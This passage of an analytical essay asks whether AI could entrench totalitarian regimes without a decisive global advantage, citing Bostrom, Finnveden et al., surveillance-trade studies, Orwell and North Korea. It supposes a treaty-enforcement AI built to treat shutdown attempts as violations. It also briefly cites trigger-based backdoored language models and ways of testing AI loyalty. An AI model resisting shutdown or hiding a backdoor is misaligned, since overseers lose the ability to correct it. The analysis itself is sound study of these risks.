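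Policing would not help when the danger comes from states, as it would if a new weapon gave a great advantage to whichever state struck first. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could order all states to give up the weapon and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. Alternatively, it could keep its own nuclear arsenal as a safeguard against any state that tried to rearm.

A world institution that holds the world's only nuclear weapons provides the clearest counterexample to the claim that lock-in requires a decisive advantage. States would have disarmed by agreement, perhaps while their AI and economies were evenly matched. A faction that took over the institution's leadership would then control those weapons without having been ahead of any state.

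Such an institution might also have authority over life inside free countries. If a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to watch its citizens closely. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. A global authority that could overrule such a refusal could impose surveillance on everyone. Anyone who captured that authority would already have a surveillance system, but to make it totalitarian they would still have to add an ideology and demand obedience to it.

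Bostrom does not recommend all this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which other considerations could outweigh. Readers have often mistaken this for a recommendation. The EA Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* at one point referred to "Bostrom's plan". When a commenter objected, its author admitted to sloppy language but still rejected Bostrom's narrower argument.

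Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group took over a world government, political progress might end, because the new rulers could forbid any experiment that would show a better way. He calls a surveillance system built in advance and left on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". But he thinks waiting to build one is also risky, because governments might have only hours or days between learning of a dangerous discovery and needing the system. A project begun calmly, with safeguards, might also forestall a worse one begun in a panic. One safeguard would be to make the system work only when several independent parties give permission.

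The law professor Lerner rejects the general inference that global threats call for global governance. He thinks it rests on little more than the shared word "global" and fails because the threats differ so much. Bostrom's own examples partly support him. Better policing within each country would be enough to deal with some of the threats, leaving no world institution to capture. The danger of capture comes from the threats that need strong global governance, with or without extra policing.

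### Two ways to a world government

Caplan allowed a few centuries for a world government to appear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons it might take much less time. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, including new weapons of mass destruction.

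They see two ways this could lead to global government. One country might pull so far ahead that it effectively governs the rest of the world, whether or not it claims to. Or states might agree to create a global authority, for instance to control the new dangers. Only the first requires a decisive advantage. Bostrom similarly says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, either one dominant superpower or a strong multilateral institution could stabilise the world.

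Creating a world authority by agreement is more dangerous when it happens quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all have appeared within eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Diplomats designing a world authority at that pace would have little time to work out how to remove a bad leader or close the institution down.

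### How AI enforcement could make a treaty hard to leave

Today a government can leave most treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Other countries may punish a state that leaves, but they have to agree on the punishment and then keep enforcing it at their own expense.

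AI could make the punishment much more certain. States might train an AI system to apply an agreed text, let each side's experts inspect it, and give it control over something they all need, such as the chips in every large data centre. It would look for violations and cut off the violator without waiting for anyone to vote. Let *G* be what a state gains by leaving, *L* the penalty, and *p* the chance that it suffers the penalty. Leaving pays if

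G > pL.

Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 15. If the state thinks there is a 50 percent chance of punishment, its expected loss is 7.5 and it leaves. If AI enforcement raises the chance to 95 percent, the expected loss is 14.25 and it stays.

This would be valuable in a treaty against biological weapons, but it would work equally well for a treaty with terrible terms. All the members might come to regret such a treaty, yet each would still lose by leaving first. They could leave only together, and how easily they could do so would depend on the design of the enforcement system. If a majority vote can switch the system off, the commitment lasts only as long as a majority supports it. If its makers designed it to treat any shutdown attempt as a violation, even a unanimous decision might not stop it, and it could go on pursuing the treaty's aims long after the signatories were dead.

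For an unbreakable treaty to create a dictatorship, somebody would have to put oppressive terms into it at the start, or gain control over how the AI system enforcing it interprets the text and who can update that system. The developer could also give the system a secret loyalty, as in a national coup. If the system controlled enough chips or weapons, the developer might take control of the treaty's enforcement worldwide without commanding any soldiers.

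### Vetoes, exits and expiry dates

Existing international bodies would be of little use to a dictator. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its substantive decisions. The United Nations has no army and borrows peacekeepers from its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under a limited mandate and has no troops to use against a government that cheats. Anyone who captured the leadership of either organisation would gain a staff, a budget and a good deal of confidential information, but no means of ruling the member states.

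Separate national forces provide the most protection because the other safeguards depend on them. A right to withdraw does little for a country that has already given up its weapons, and an authority with the world's only nuclear arsenal could ignore the limits of its mandate. A complete counterexample to the claim therefore requires states to give up their ability to resist, not just join an organisation with an ambitious charter.

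Governments have refused to give a world authority this kind of power before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, and no country could have vetoed punishment for its violations. The Soviet Union rejected it. The two countries then spent decades in fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament. At the peak, the world's nuclear states had 70,000 warheads. Bostrom uses this history to argue that nobody should count on governments to cooperate at the last minute. The same history is equally good evidence that no world authority powerful enough to be worth capturing will appear soon.

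Vetoes can also protect a tyranny. If an emergency power continues until the members repeal it, one member that has fallen under a dictator can veto the repeal. MacAskill has proposed that new global arrangements be explicitly temporary. The power would then lapse unless the members renewed it, and any free country with a veto could end it by blocking its renewal.

An expiry date can be extended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years from 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They had good reasons, but members of a much more dangerous institution might do the same in a frightening period. The authority would also have to lose its physical power when its mandate ended, because leaders who still held the weapons and the access codes could stay in power.

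The international agreements of 2026 fall far short of creating a powerful world institution. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. A contact channel and a series of talks might help prevent a war, but they do not put either country's weapons or computing power under anyone else's control.

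Such a dialogue could lead to world dictatorship only if it grew into a body with inspectors inside both countries, control over their chips, and enough force to defeat either of them. A disaster could speed this up. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People that frightened might also accept a world police force. Without such a disaster, a coup in one great power is the more likely danger, because its army, police and data centres already answer to a single government.

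## How AI can secure a regime at home

A dictator who controls one state still faces the threats that people may resist him and that he will eventually die. Both threats are domestic, so he might be able to remove them without being stronger than anyone abroad. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed account of how AI could help him do this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AGI but not superintelligence, because AI about as capable as a human seems enough for their argument. They argue that extreme stability is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

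### Storing what the regime wants

Ideologies change partly because their founders are no longer there to explain them. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. A regime with AGI could have an AI system question the dictator for years about hypothetical cases, then save that system and run it whenever a new problem arose. If whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) became possible, the dictator could store a copy of his own mind.

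Stored data can become corrupted, but computers can correct errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 100,000. Long calculations are also cheap to protect, because the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation with a billion steps needs about one and a half times as much protective hardware as one with a million.

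The arithmetic holds only if errors are independent, and a fire can destroy every copy in a building at once, so the regime would keep copies in separate places. The ruler of a large country could do this within his own borders, without any lead over other states. A nuclear war might still destroy all his sites, while a global regime would have a better chance of keeping one.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

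Some revolts succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government, and the heavily armed security forces let them pass. The Stasi, the country's secret police, had roughly one full-time employee for every 180 citizens, but the regime still fell. AI soldiers and police would not have had sympathies, though somebody would still have had to order them to shoot.

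Other revolts succeed even though the state's supporters fight for it. Finnveden et al. think this would be implausible if the regime were powerful enough compared with its population. In both cases, the outcome depends on the regime's strength against its own people. An army of loyal machines that had no chance against a foreign great power could still defeat an unarmed crowd.

The larger doubt is whether the AI would obey the regime, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could eventually be more dependable than human officials, because designers might build it without the desires for survival and status that distract people, test it in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps read its reasoning directly.

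A regime that wanted lock-in would also have an easier alignment problem than a company trying to build the best AI in the world. It could make do with human-level systems whose values only roughly matched its own. If it had no rivals, it could also use slow and expensive methods to check those systems, because it could ban any AI that worked faster but was less reliable.

A regime with rivals can't count on having time to test whether its AI is loyal. If a neighbouring country's AI improves every month, a dictator who spends five years testing each new system will have obsolete weapons and factories. He could use old, trusted AI for his police and newer AI for his army, but then the systems he trusts least would have the most firepower. World dominance therefore makes it easier to build a loyal AI state, though a regime doesn't need world dominance to suppress a revolt.

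### What happens when the ruler dies

AI systems don't age, and a regime can restore destroyed ones from copies. Whether this solves the problem of succession depends on whom the systems obey.

If the army's AI obeys whoever is general secretary of the ruling party, the succession problem is as serious as before, and perhaps worse. Khrushchev and Gorbachev had to work through officials, many of whom had reasons to resist them. A reformer who inherited an obedient AI state could close the prison camps almost immediately. A hard-line successor could undo the reforms just as quickly, so policy might swing more sharply from one ruler to the next.

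If the AI instead obeys the dead ruler's recorded goals, his successors have little to decide. This is the arrangement that would produce lock-in, but the ruler would have to want it. He might change his mind at seventy about orders he gave at fifty, and a system strict enough to ignore future reformers might also ignore him. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. The ruler could have the system obey him while he lived and fix its goals only at his death. His colleagues would then have a strong reason to alter the system while he was ill, or to convince it that he was already dead.

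AI could also help a party choose human successors by testing their loyalty, as Caplan feared brain scans might. The party could record an official's private conversations for decades and have AI search them for signs of doubt. None of these methods requires the party to be stronger than a foreign state.

A regime wouldn't have to settle all this at the start. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that it could first make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to develop better methods, and then extend its expected life to a few centuries. A dictator who only wanted to stay in power until he died might therefore leave his successors most of what a permanent regime would need.

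### Keeping the goals from drifting

Storing a goal perfectly doesn't guarantee that the systems pursuing it will stay the same. An AI that polices speech has to learn new slang, new jokes and new political arguments. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and beliefs, so learning can change them. If AI works in a similar way, ten years of reading dissidents might change what the system wants. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions:

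- Reset systems often to a version that has already passed its tests.
- For important decisions, start fresh copies of the original system, give them the facts in different orders, and compare their answers.
- Have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot.
- Keep troublesome arguments away from the systems altogether.

Testing could still miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw something its testers were unable to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Hubinger and colleagues used a simpler trigger when they trained language models to misbehave in a particular year. Tools that show how a system reaches its decisions might expose this kind of disloyalty. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually develop AGI transparent enough for this, if it chose its systems partly for transparency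 and spent heavily on analysing them.

They call their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution "solid", but are less certain about those on loyalty and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, yet they can't identify and rule out every possible source of change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

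### The price of a watcher

An extreme way to prevent a revolt would be to assign one AI watcher to every person. In 2022, Finnveden and his co-authors estimated that eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and together probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, running each watcher on eight chips would cost about $87,600 per person per year.

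They added that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After another decade, a watcher would cost $14,600 a year at the slow rate and $292 at the fast one. World output per person is roughly $14,000 a year, so a watcher for every person would take more than the world's entire output at the slow rate and about 2 percent of it at the fast one.

Since then, prices have fallen at closer to the slow rate. In 2025, specialist cloud companies rented out Nvidia's newer H100 chip for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. About two and a half H100s match the eight A100s at the kind of arithmetic AI mostly uses, so a watcher would cost $44,000 to $66,000 a year. At the slow rate, the price would have fallen to about $51,000 after three years.

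At 2025 prices, watching everyone constantly would therefore cost three to five times world output. A police state would have little reason to do this, since people sleep for a third of the day and spend much of the rest doing nothing of political interest. If cheap software selected only 1 percent of each person's time for the expensive monitoring, the cost would fall to between $440 and $660 per person a year, or 3 to 5 percent of world output. Bostrom's estimate for his panopticon, in which software also does the first screening, is lower still, at $140.

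All these figures assume that a computer matching the brain's speed could do a secret policeman's job. It would also need the right software, and nobody knows exactly how much computing the brain does. Chip supply is another limit. To watch everyone in a country of 100 million for 1 percent of the time, a regime would need a million AI watchers running at any moment, which would take about 2.5 million H100s. A rival that led the world in chips could refuse to sell them, which could delay a poorer dictatorship for years. But the dictatorship would need only enough chips to watch its own people, however many more the rival had.

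A regime this secure might be a permanent dictatorship without being totalitarian. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that a ruler with truly loyal AI would have much less reason to suppress ideas, because people who came to hate him could do nothing about it. He might let them write what they liked. AI would make it easier to control what people think but would also remove one of the main reasons for doing so, so whether the regime was totalitarian would depend on whether the ruler wanted that control for its own sake.

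### Which steps need power abroad

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Some parts of the argument depend heavily on this assumption, while others barely depend on it.

| Step | Does it require dominance over foreign states? |
|---|---|
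| Storing the regime's goals | No, if it has enough secure sites at home |
| Replacing soldiers and officials | No |
| Watching its own population | No, but it must be able to get the chips |
| Relying on slow, heavily tested AI | Largely, because rivals with faster AI could overtake it |
| Halting research to prevent drift | Yes, unless every strong rival also stops |
| Stopping anyone from building a rival power | Yes |
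| Surviving a foreign attack | No, if it can deter one |

Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. A regime with strong rivals can't safely stop changing, so this conclusion depends heavily on dominance abroad, but their arguments about revolt and succession hardly depend on it.

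A regime without dominance would need its deterrent to work for as long as it hoped to last. Even if its missile submarines were safe for twenty years, a regime that hoped to last a thousand would have to keep inventing, and keep its AI loyal as it did so. This is a new form of Caplan's dilemma, because new ideas could change the AI as well as the officials. The dilemma makes lock-in harder for a state with rivals, but it doesn't show that the state must overpower them.

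### Protest and facial recognition in China

AGI-based regimes don't exist, so the evidence concerns much simpler tools. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial recognition helped the Chinese authorities control protest. It used almost three million government contracts to identify purchases by local police and other security agencies, and matched these with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

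It's harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy more equipment where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the equipment seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that normally leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

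Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the remaining jobs were skilled desk work. This is a small step towards a state that depends on fewer people. The companies selling the technology produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, within two years of winning their first contract from an area with recent unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore help to pay for better AI, which weakens the argument that a dictatorship must choose between control and innovation.

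The study is carefully designed, but its result is narrow. It counts demands and threats as unrest, as well as protests, and most of the unrest was local. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. If Caplan is right that disillusioned insiders were the greater danger, the study also measures the less important threat, and cameras that can identify protesters can't show the party's leaders which of their colleagues is another Gorbachev.

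### Buying control from abroad

Trade data support Clare's point that a government can buy this technology instead of inventing it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to 136. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more in such years, and neither group bought more of China's other advanced technology.

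This evidence is easy to overinterpret. Strong democracies made more deals on average than the other countries, 18.2 against 8.5. The political pattern appears in comparisons with trade in other advanced technologies and in the choice of China as a supplier. The data also come largely from public announcements, so they may omit sales that companies kept quiet.

Researchers reported in the Taipei Times (2024) that when countries bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, their political institutions declined around the same time. They did not conclude that AI caused the decline, because a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and weaken elections. They also reported suggestive evidence that heavy buyers were less likely than similar countries to become mature democracies later.

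Even with these limits, the trade data are some evidence against the claim that lock-in requires a lead in AI. Most of the buyers were far behind the leaders in AI, yet they obtained tools they could use against their own citizens. They did become dependent on foreign suppliers, who might withhold updates or spy on them.

### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They used public records, investigations and technical audits to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present use. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that helped authorities coerce people or avoid scrutiny.

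In Xinjiang, a Chinese police platform combines data from cameras, phones, medical records and electricity use to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Yet investigators found that fairly simple rules, rather than AI predictions, determined whom to detain. Moscow introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, it had reportedly led police to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters preemptively before major holidays.

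Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can help authoritarian rule without being highly capable. If so, a regime doesn't need to wait for AGI, let alone win a race to build it. But the study covers only six systems, chosen partly because they were used for surveillance or policing, so it can't establish how common such uses are. The researchers also left the features that might restrain abuse for later work. Those features clearly matter, since Amsterdam's officials scrapped their welfare-fraud system after tests found bias, while Sfera and the Xinjiang platform continued to expand.

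### Years of rule and centuries of rule

Autocracy has spread while these tools have been available. V-Dem's latest count is 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74 percent of the world's people under autocratic rule, according to the free-expression organisation WEXFO (2026). *Democracy Report 2026* (V-Dem Institute, 2026) puts that share at 50 percent in 2005. It also estimates that in 2025, 41 percent of people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic, up from 9 percent twenty years earlier.

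By Our World in Data's count, the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, mostly because India, with 1.4 billion people, is now classed as an autocracy. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and few of these autocracies are totalitarian. V-Dem estimates that the level of democracy for the average person is back where it was in 1978. That is a severe loss, but the level rose for decades before it fell, so it is hardly locked in.

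Evidence from a few years also can't establish that a regime would last for centuries. If AI halved the ruler's 6 percent yearly chance of losing power in the earlier example, his average reign would rise from about sixteen years to thirty-three, which would be terrible for the people living under him. But the chance of such a regime lasting a thousand years would be 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in ten trillion.

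For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual risk of falling would have to be about 0.07 percent. If all of today's 92 autocracies had the same risk, researchers would have to watch them for about 47 years without seeing one fall to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low, and they would still have to assume that it stayed constant afterwards. The Chinese study is good evidence that AI can make protest less likely, but it covers only seven years of local unrest, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a regime could last for centuries.

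### How AI could weaken a ruler

Dictators' opponents can use AI too. Research cited by Beraja and colleagues shows that earlier advances in communication, including social media, helped protest movements in many countries. A model that runs on an ordinary laptop could help dissidents disguise their writing, translate banned books or find holes in a censorship system. The government would still have far more computing power, and it could search people's laptops. Dissidents have their best chance when they need to exploit only one weakness. Finnveden and colleagues say that their main uncertainty about military threats to a dominant institution is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage where power is highly centralised. For example, one hack could disable a whole army if all its units ran the same software.

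AI could also mislead the ruler. In a country of 100 million people where 10,000 are plotting against the government, a system that classifies 99 percent of people correctly would find 9,900 of the plotters but also accuse about a million innocent people. A ruler willing to detain them all might still prevent a revolt, but he would not know which prisoners were dangerous, and he would give the families of the innocent ones a reason to hate him.

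Better data might not help a regime much, because people who know they are being watched hide what they think. An AI trained on their public praise could produce reports that the regime is popular even when it is about to fall. Officials could make this worse by training the system to please their superiors, just as they might once have falsified reports themselves.

Finally, the AI might stop obeying. If nobody solves the alignment problem before AGI spreads, Finnveden and his co-authors expect that misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than human dictators. Having many copies vote would remove random errors, but copies of one system may share a flaw and all vote the same way. For the same reason, an army of identical machines could all turn against the ruler on the same day, after he had dismissed the soldiers who might have defended him. Competition with rival states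 would add to the danger by pressing him to put new AI in command before he had finished testing it.

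## Several entrenched regimes with no dominant power

Strong rivals might put much less pressure on a dictator if they were dictatorships too. Suppose the world's three great powers all became permanent police states and none could conquer the others. None would have a decisive advantage, yet most people would live under totalitarianism with little hope of its ending. If such a world could exist and last, global totalitarian lock-in would not require a decisive advantage, at least where "global" means that every major state is totalitarian.

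### Orwell's three super-states

George Orwell described a world like this in his October 1945 *Tribune* article *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that rebels can get cheap weapons such as muskets, but only states can afford fleets of bombers. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of building an atomic bomb, so he expected it to strengthen their governments against small states and their own people. He thought these powers would most likely agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another. They would then be safe from conquest and revolt, and he found it hard to see what could upset the balance except slow changes in population.

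In his 1947 essay *The Future of Socialism*, Orwell compared a world divided among super-states with two other possible futures: an American attack on the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, and a nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation. He called the super-states the worst of the three and thought they might remain static for thousands of years.

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes three totalitarian states, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, in a forbidden book that the novel's hero reads. They are so evenly matched, and so well protected by oceans, distance or large populations, that no two of them could conquer the third. Each can supply nearly all its own needs, so it has little to gain from conquest. They once dropped hundreds of atomic bombs on one another, but their rulers stopped when they realised that a few more would end their own power. They still fight,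 mostly over territory between Tangier and Hong Kong that contains about a fifth of the world's people.

The fighting helps each regime at home. It uses up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and educated, and therefore harder to rule. It keeps party members frightened and obedient. It also gives the regime a reason to forbid all contact with foreigners, whom citizens would find to be much like themselves. Orwell writes that the three states "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". He adds that a permanent peace would work just as well, because each regime would still be safe from conquest.

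None of the three states ever gains a significant lead over the others. They needed large regional leads to form, since Russia absorbed Europe and the United States absorbed the British Empire. But a decisive advantage would mean being strong enough to defeat all rivals together, and a state that can absorb its neighbours may be far weaker than that.

Orwell's super-states are better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely, because his forecast did badly. He expected the bomb to make the outlook for colonised peoples even more hopeless, but most European colonies became independent within thirty years. He expected closed empires ruled by oligarchies, but the western bloc stayed largely democratic and the Soviet bloc opened up and broke apart.

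### Which pressures remain

Rivals have threatened totalitarian regimes through war, technological competition, support for exiles, and the example of a better life. When every rival is totalitarian, none provides that example. An official from Orwell's Oceania who visited Eurasia would find the same shortages and the same worship of a leader. Caplan thought comparison with non-totalitarian societies was probably the main reason new leaders moderated totalitarian rule. In 1947, the only way Orwell could imagine to avoid the super-states was to show the world a large community where people were relatively free and happy, and he thought only western Europe could provide one.

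War and technological competition can threaten a totalitarian regime even when its rivals are also totalitarian. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 threatened Stalin's rule far more than any democracy ever did. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, war is harmless to the regimes because nobody can win it, and technological competition is harmless because science has almost stopped everywhere. Orwell's explanation is that invention needs a habit of free inquiry that a strictly regimented society can't allow.

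The arrangement is fragile because if one state revived its laboratories, the others would have to do the same or fall behind. Orwell avoids the problem by having all three states search constantly for new weapons and always fail. AI makes their constant failure harder to believe, since a regime might have machines invent its weapons without letting any human think freely.

If a dictator's enemies fled to a totalitarian rival, the rival might shelter them and use them against him, as Vietnam did with defectors from the Khmer Rouge, or send them back in exchange for its own exiled enemies.

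A world without free countries would reliably remove only one of the four pressures. For the others to stop mattering, each regime must also be safe from attack and able to keep pace with its rivals. Nuclear weapons now provide much of that safety, though AI might weaken it. Caplan's figure of 0.1 percent for a world that keeps its present number of countries doesn't show that lock-in under several regimes is unlikely, because it covers only the chance of a world government.

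### How North Korea has lasted

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without a lead over any of its main rivals. The regime has survived a famine, two successions and the collapse of most other Communist governments, while bordering a far richer South Korea whose people speak the same language. American officials and experts repeatedly expected it to fall. Byman and Lind (2010), in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, cite one team of experts who gave the regime five years, and the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, who thought in 2003 that its economy was close to collapse. Byman and Lind themselves judged that the regime was in no danger from coups or revolution but had not prepared adequately for the death of Kim Jong Il. He died in 2011, and his son Kim Jong Un took over.

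Foreign patrons, geography and nuclear weapons have all protected the regime, but not equally at all times.

Patrons mattered most at the beginning. In autumn 1950, American-led forces captured Pyongyang and advanced towards the Chinese border, and the regime survived because China sent an army. For the rest of the Cold War, the regime shifted between Moscow and Beijing to get as much support as it could from each. After Soviet aid ended, the economy collapsed and at least hundreds of thousands of people died of hunger. The regime survived with China as its remaining patron.

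Geography has helped the North Korean regime in two ways. North Korea borders China, which has a strong interest in keeping American troops away from that border and is therefore more likely to support the regime. Seoul, the South Korean capital, is only about 50 kilometres from the North, within reach of its artillery. When the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean nuclear reactor in 1994, the destruction that would probably result from any war that might follow was a strong argument against it. The country's mountains are a disadvantage, because they leave it short of farmland and dependent on others for food.

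Nuclear weapons can't explain most of this history, because North Korea first tested one in 2006, when the regime was 58 years old. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers and leaders' writings, finds that the Soviet collapse strengthened the leadership's belief that it needed its own weapons and should not rely on a foreign nuclear umbrella. The weapons might now deter an invasion even if China withdrew its support, but China has never done so.

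None of these things would stop a general from shooting the leader. Political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens writes in Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* (2024) that Kim Jong Il reportedly faced an attempted coup and several assassination attempts. Kim Jong Un replaced his father's military supporters with civilians from the ruling party and strengthened the party's control over the army. He also varies propaganda by audience, with slogans about weeding for farmers and promises of prosperity for the Pyongyang elite if they stay loyal.

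The regime treats exiles as a threat too. It makes leaving very difficult, discredits those who get out, and tries to silence them through intimidation and sometimes murder. During the pandemic, strict controls on movement and widespread facial recognition in China made it still harder for North Koreans to escape through the country, and a free neighbour can do little for refugees who can't reach it.

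North Korea is therefore good evidence that a totalitarian regime can hold out against much stronger free rivals for three generations. This weakens the argument that a regime must eliminate its free rivals to last. It also suggests that nuclear weapons can ease Caplan's dilemma, because a closed country that falls far behind may still be too dangerous to invade.

North Korea is much weaker evidence about a world of totalitarian regimes than about a single one. It has about 26 million people, or 0.3 percent of humanity, and has relied on larger countries for food, fuel and protection. If every major state were like North Korea, none would have a richer patron to turn to.

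### Would autocracies protect one another?

Clare argues in an article for 80,000 Hours that a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, so most other countries have a strong reason to work against it. He suggests that much of the nearly $1.2 trillion NATO members spent on their militaries in 2023 might count towards that effort.

David Althaus, replying to Clare, doubted that the rest of the world would line up in this way, because autocracies often cooperate. He pointed to Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan, and to what he saw as a loose alliance between Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. If such regimes support one another, a group of them could keep its present share of the world without expanding. Free countries might leave it alone because a war would cost too much, or because they put national sovereignty ahead of ending oppression abroad.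 The arrangement's survival would also depend on how much easier it was to defend territory than to attack it.

Althaus and Clare disagreed less than their estimates suggested. Althaus was responding to a figure of about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the 0.3 percent that Clare's article now gives. His own, higher estimate also covers fanatical regimes that might not be totalitarian.

Autocracies have kept one another in power before. China rescued North Korea in 1950, and the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop Communist governments from changing course. In Czechoslovakia, Moscow was overruling reformers in the Communist party itself, so the invasion was not quite cooperation, but it kept the country Communist for another twenty-one years. North Korea has recently supplied Russia with weapons and soldiers for its war against Ukraine.

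But autocracies have also betrayed and attacked each other. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union 22 months after signing a pact with it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and China invaded Vietnam the next year, although all three had Communist governments. Russia's air force helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria for nine years but did not save him when rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024.

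In many of these cases, the autocracies cooperated against a common enemy, usually a democracy or a group of them. If the free countries disappeared, the autocracies would lose that reason to cooperate. Althaus's bloc therefore differs from Orwell's super-states. The bloc's members live beside a free world and help one another, while the super-states have no free world to resist and survive because none can defeat the others. An argument about cooperation supports the bloc scenario but gives little support to the super-state one.

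Althaus's guess that autocracies produce 20 to 25 percent of world output also depends on which countries are counted. China, India and Russia, which V-Dem classifies as autocracies, produce roughly that much by themselves. A wider count would raise the share but make the group less united. Indian and Chinese soldiers, for example, killed each other in a border clash in 2020.

Such shares can also change. About a third of the world's people lived under Communist regimes in the mid-1980s, and about a fifth do now. Someone who extrapolated from 1985 would have missed the collapse of the Soviet bloc six years later. Extrapolation will work in future only if something has changed since then, such as AI removing the domestic causes of collapse.

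### Countries that fall and never recover

Every major country could also become totalitarian without conquest or cooperation. If countries occasionally become totalitarian and never recover, then given enough time all of them will be totalitarian. Totalitarianism would then be an *absorbing state*, the term in probability theory for a condition that can be entered but not left.

Suppose a free country has a chance *f* of becoming totalitarian in any century and no chance of leaving afterwards. The probability that it has fallen after *n* centuries is

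1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If *N* countries face this risk independently, the probability that all of them have fallen is

[1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]ᴺ.

With *f* at 1 percent, an invented figure, the results are as follows.

| Centuries | One given country has fallen | All of three have fallen | All of ten have fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 65% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

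In a world of ten countries, most would probably be totalitarian after 10,000 years, but almost certainly not all. After 50,000 years, probably no free country would be left. In the meantime, a world that consolidated into Orwell's three super-states would be much more exposed to global totalitarianism than one with ten major powers, even if each country faced the same risk.

The conclusion changes completely if countries can recover. Let *e* be the chance per century that a totalitarian country becomes free. In the long run, each country is totalitarian for a fraction

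f / (f + e)

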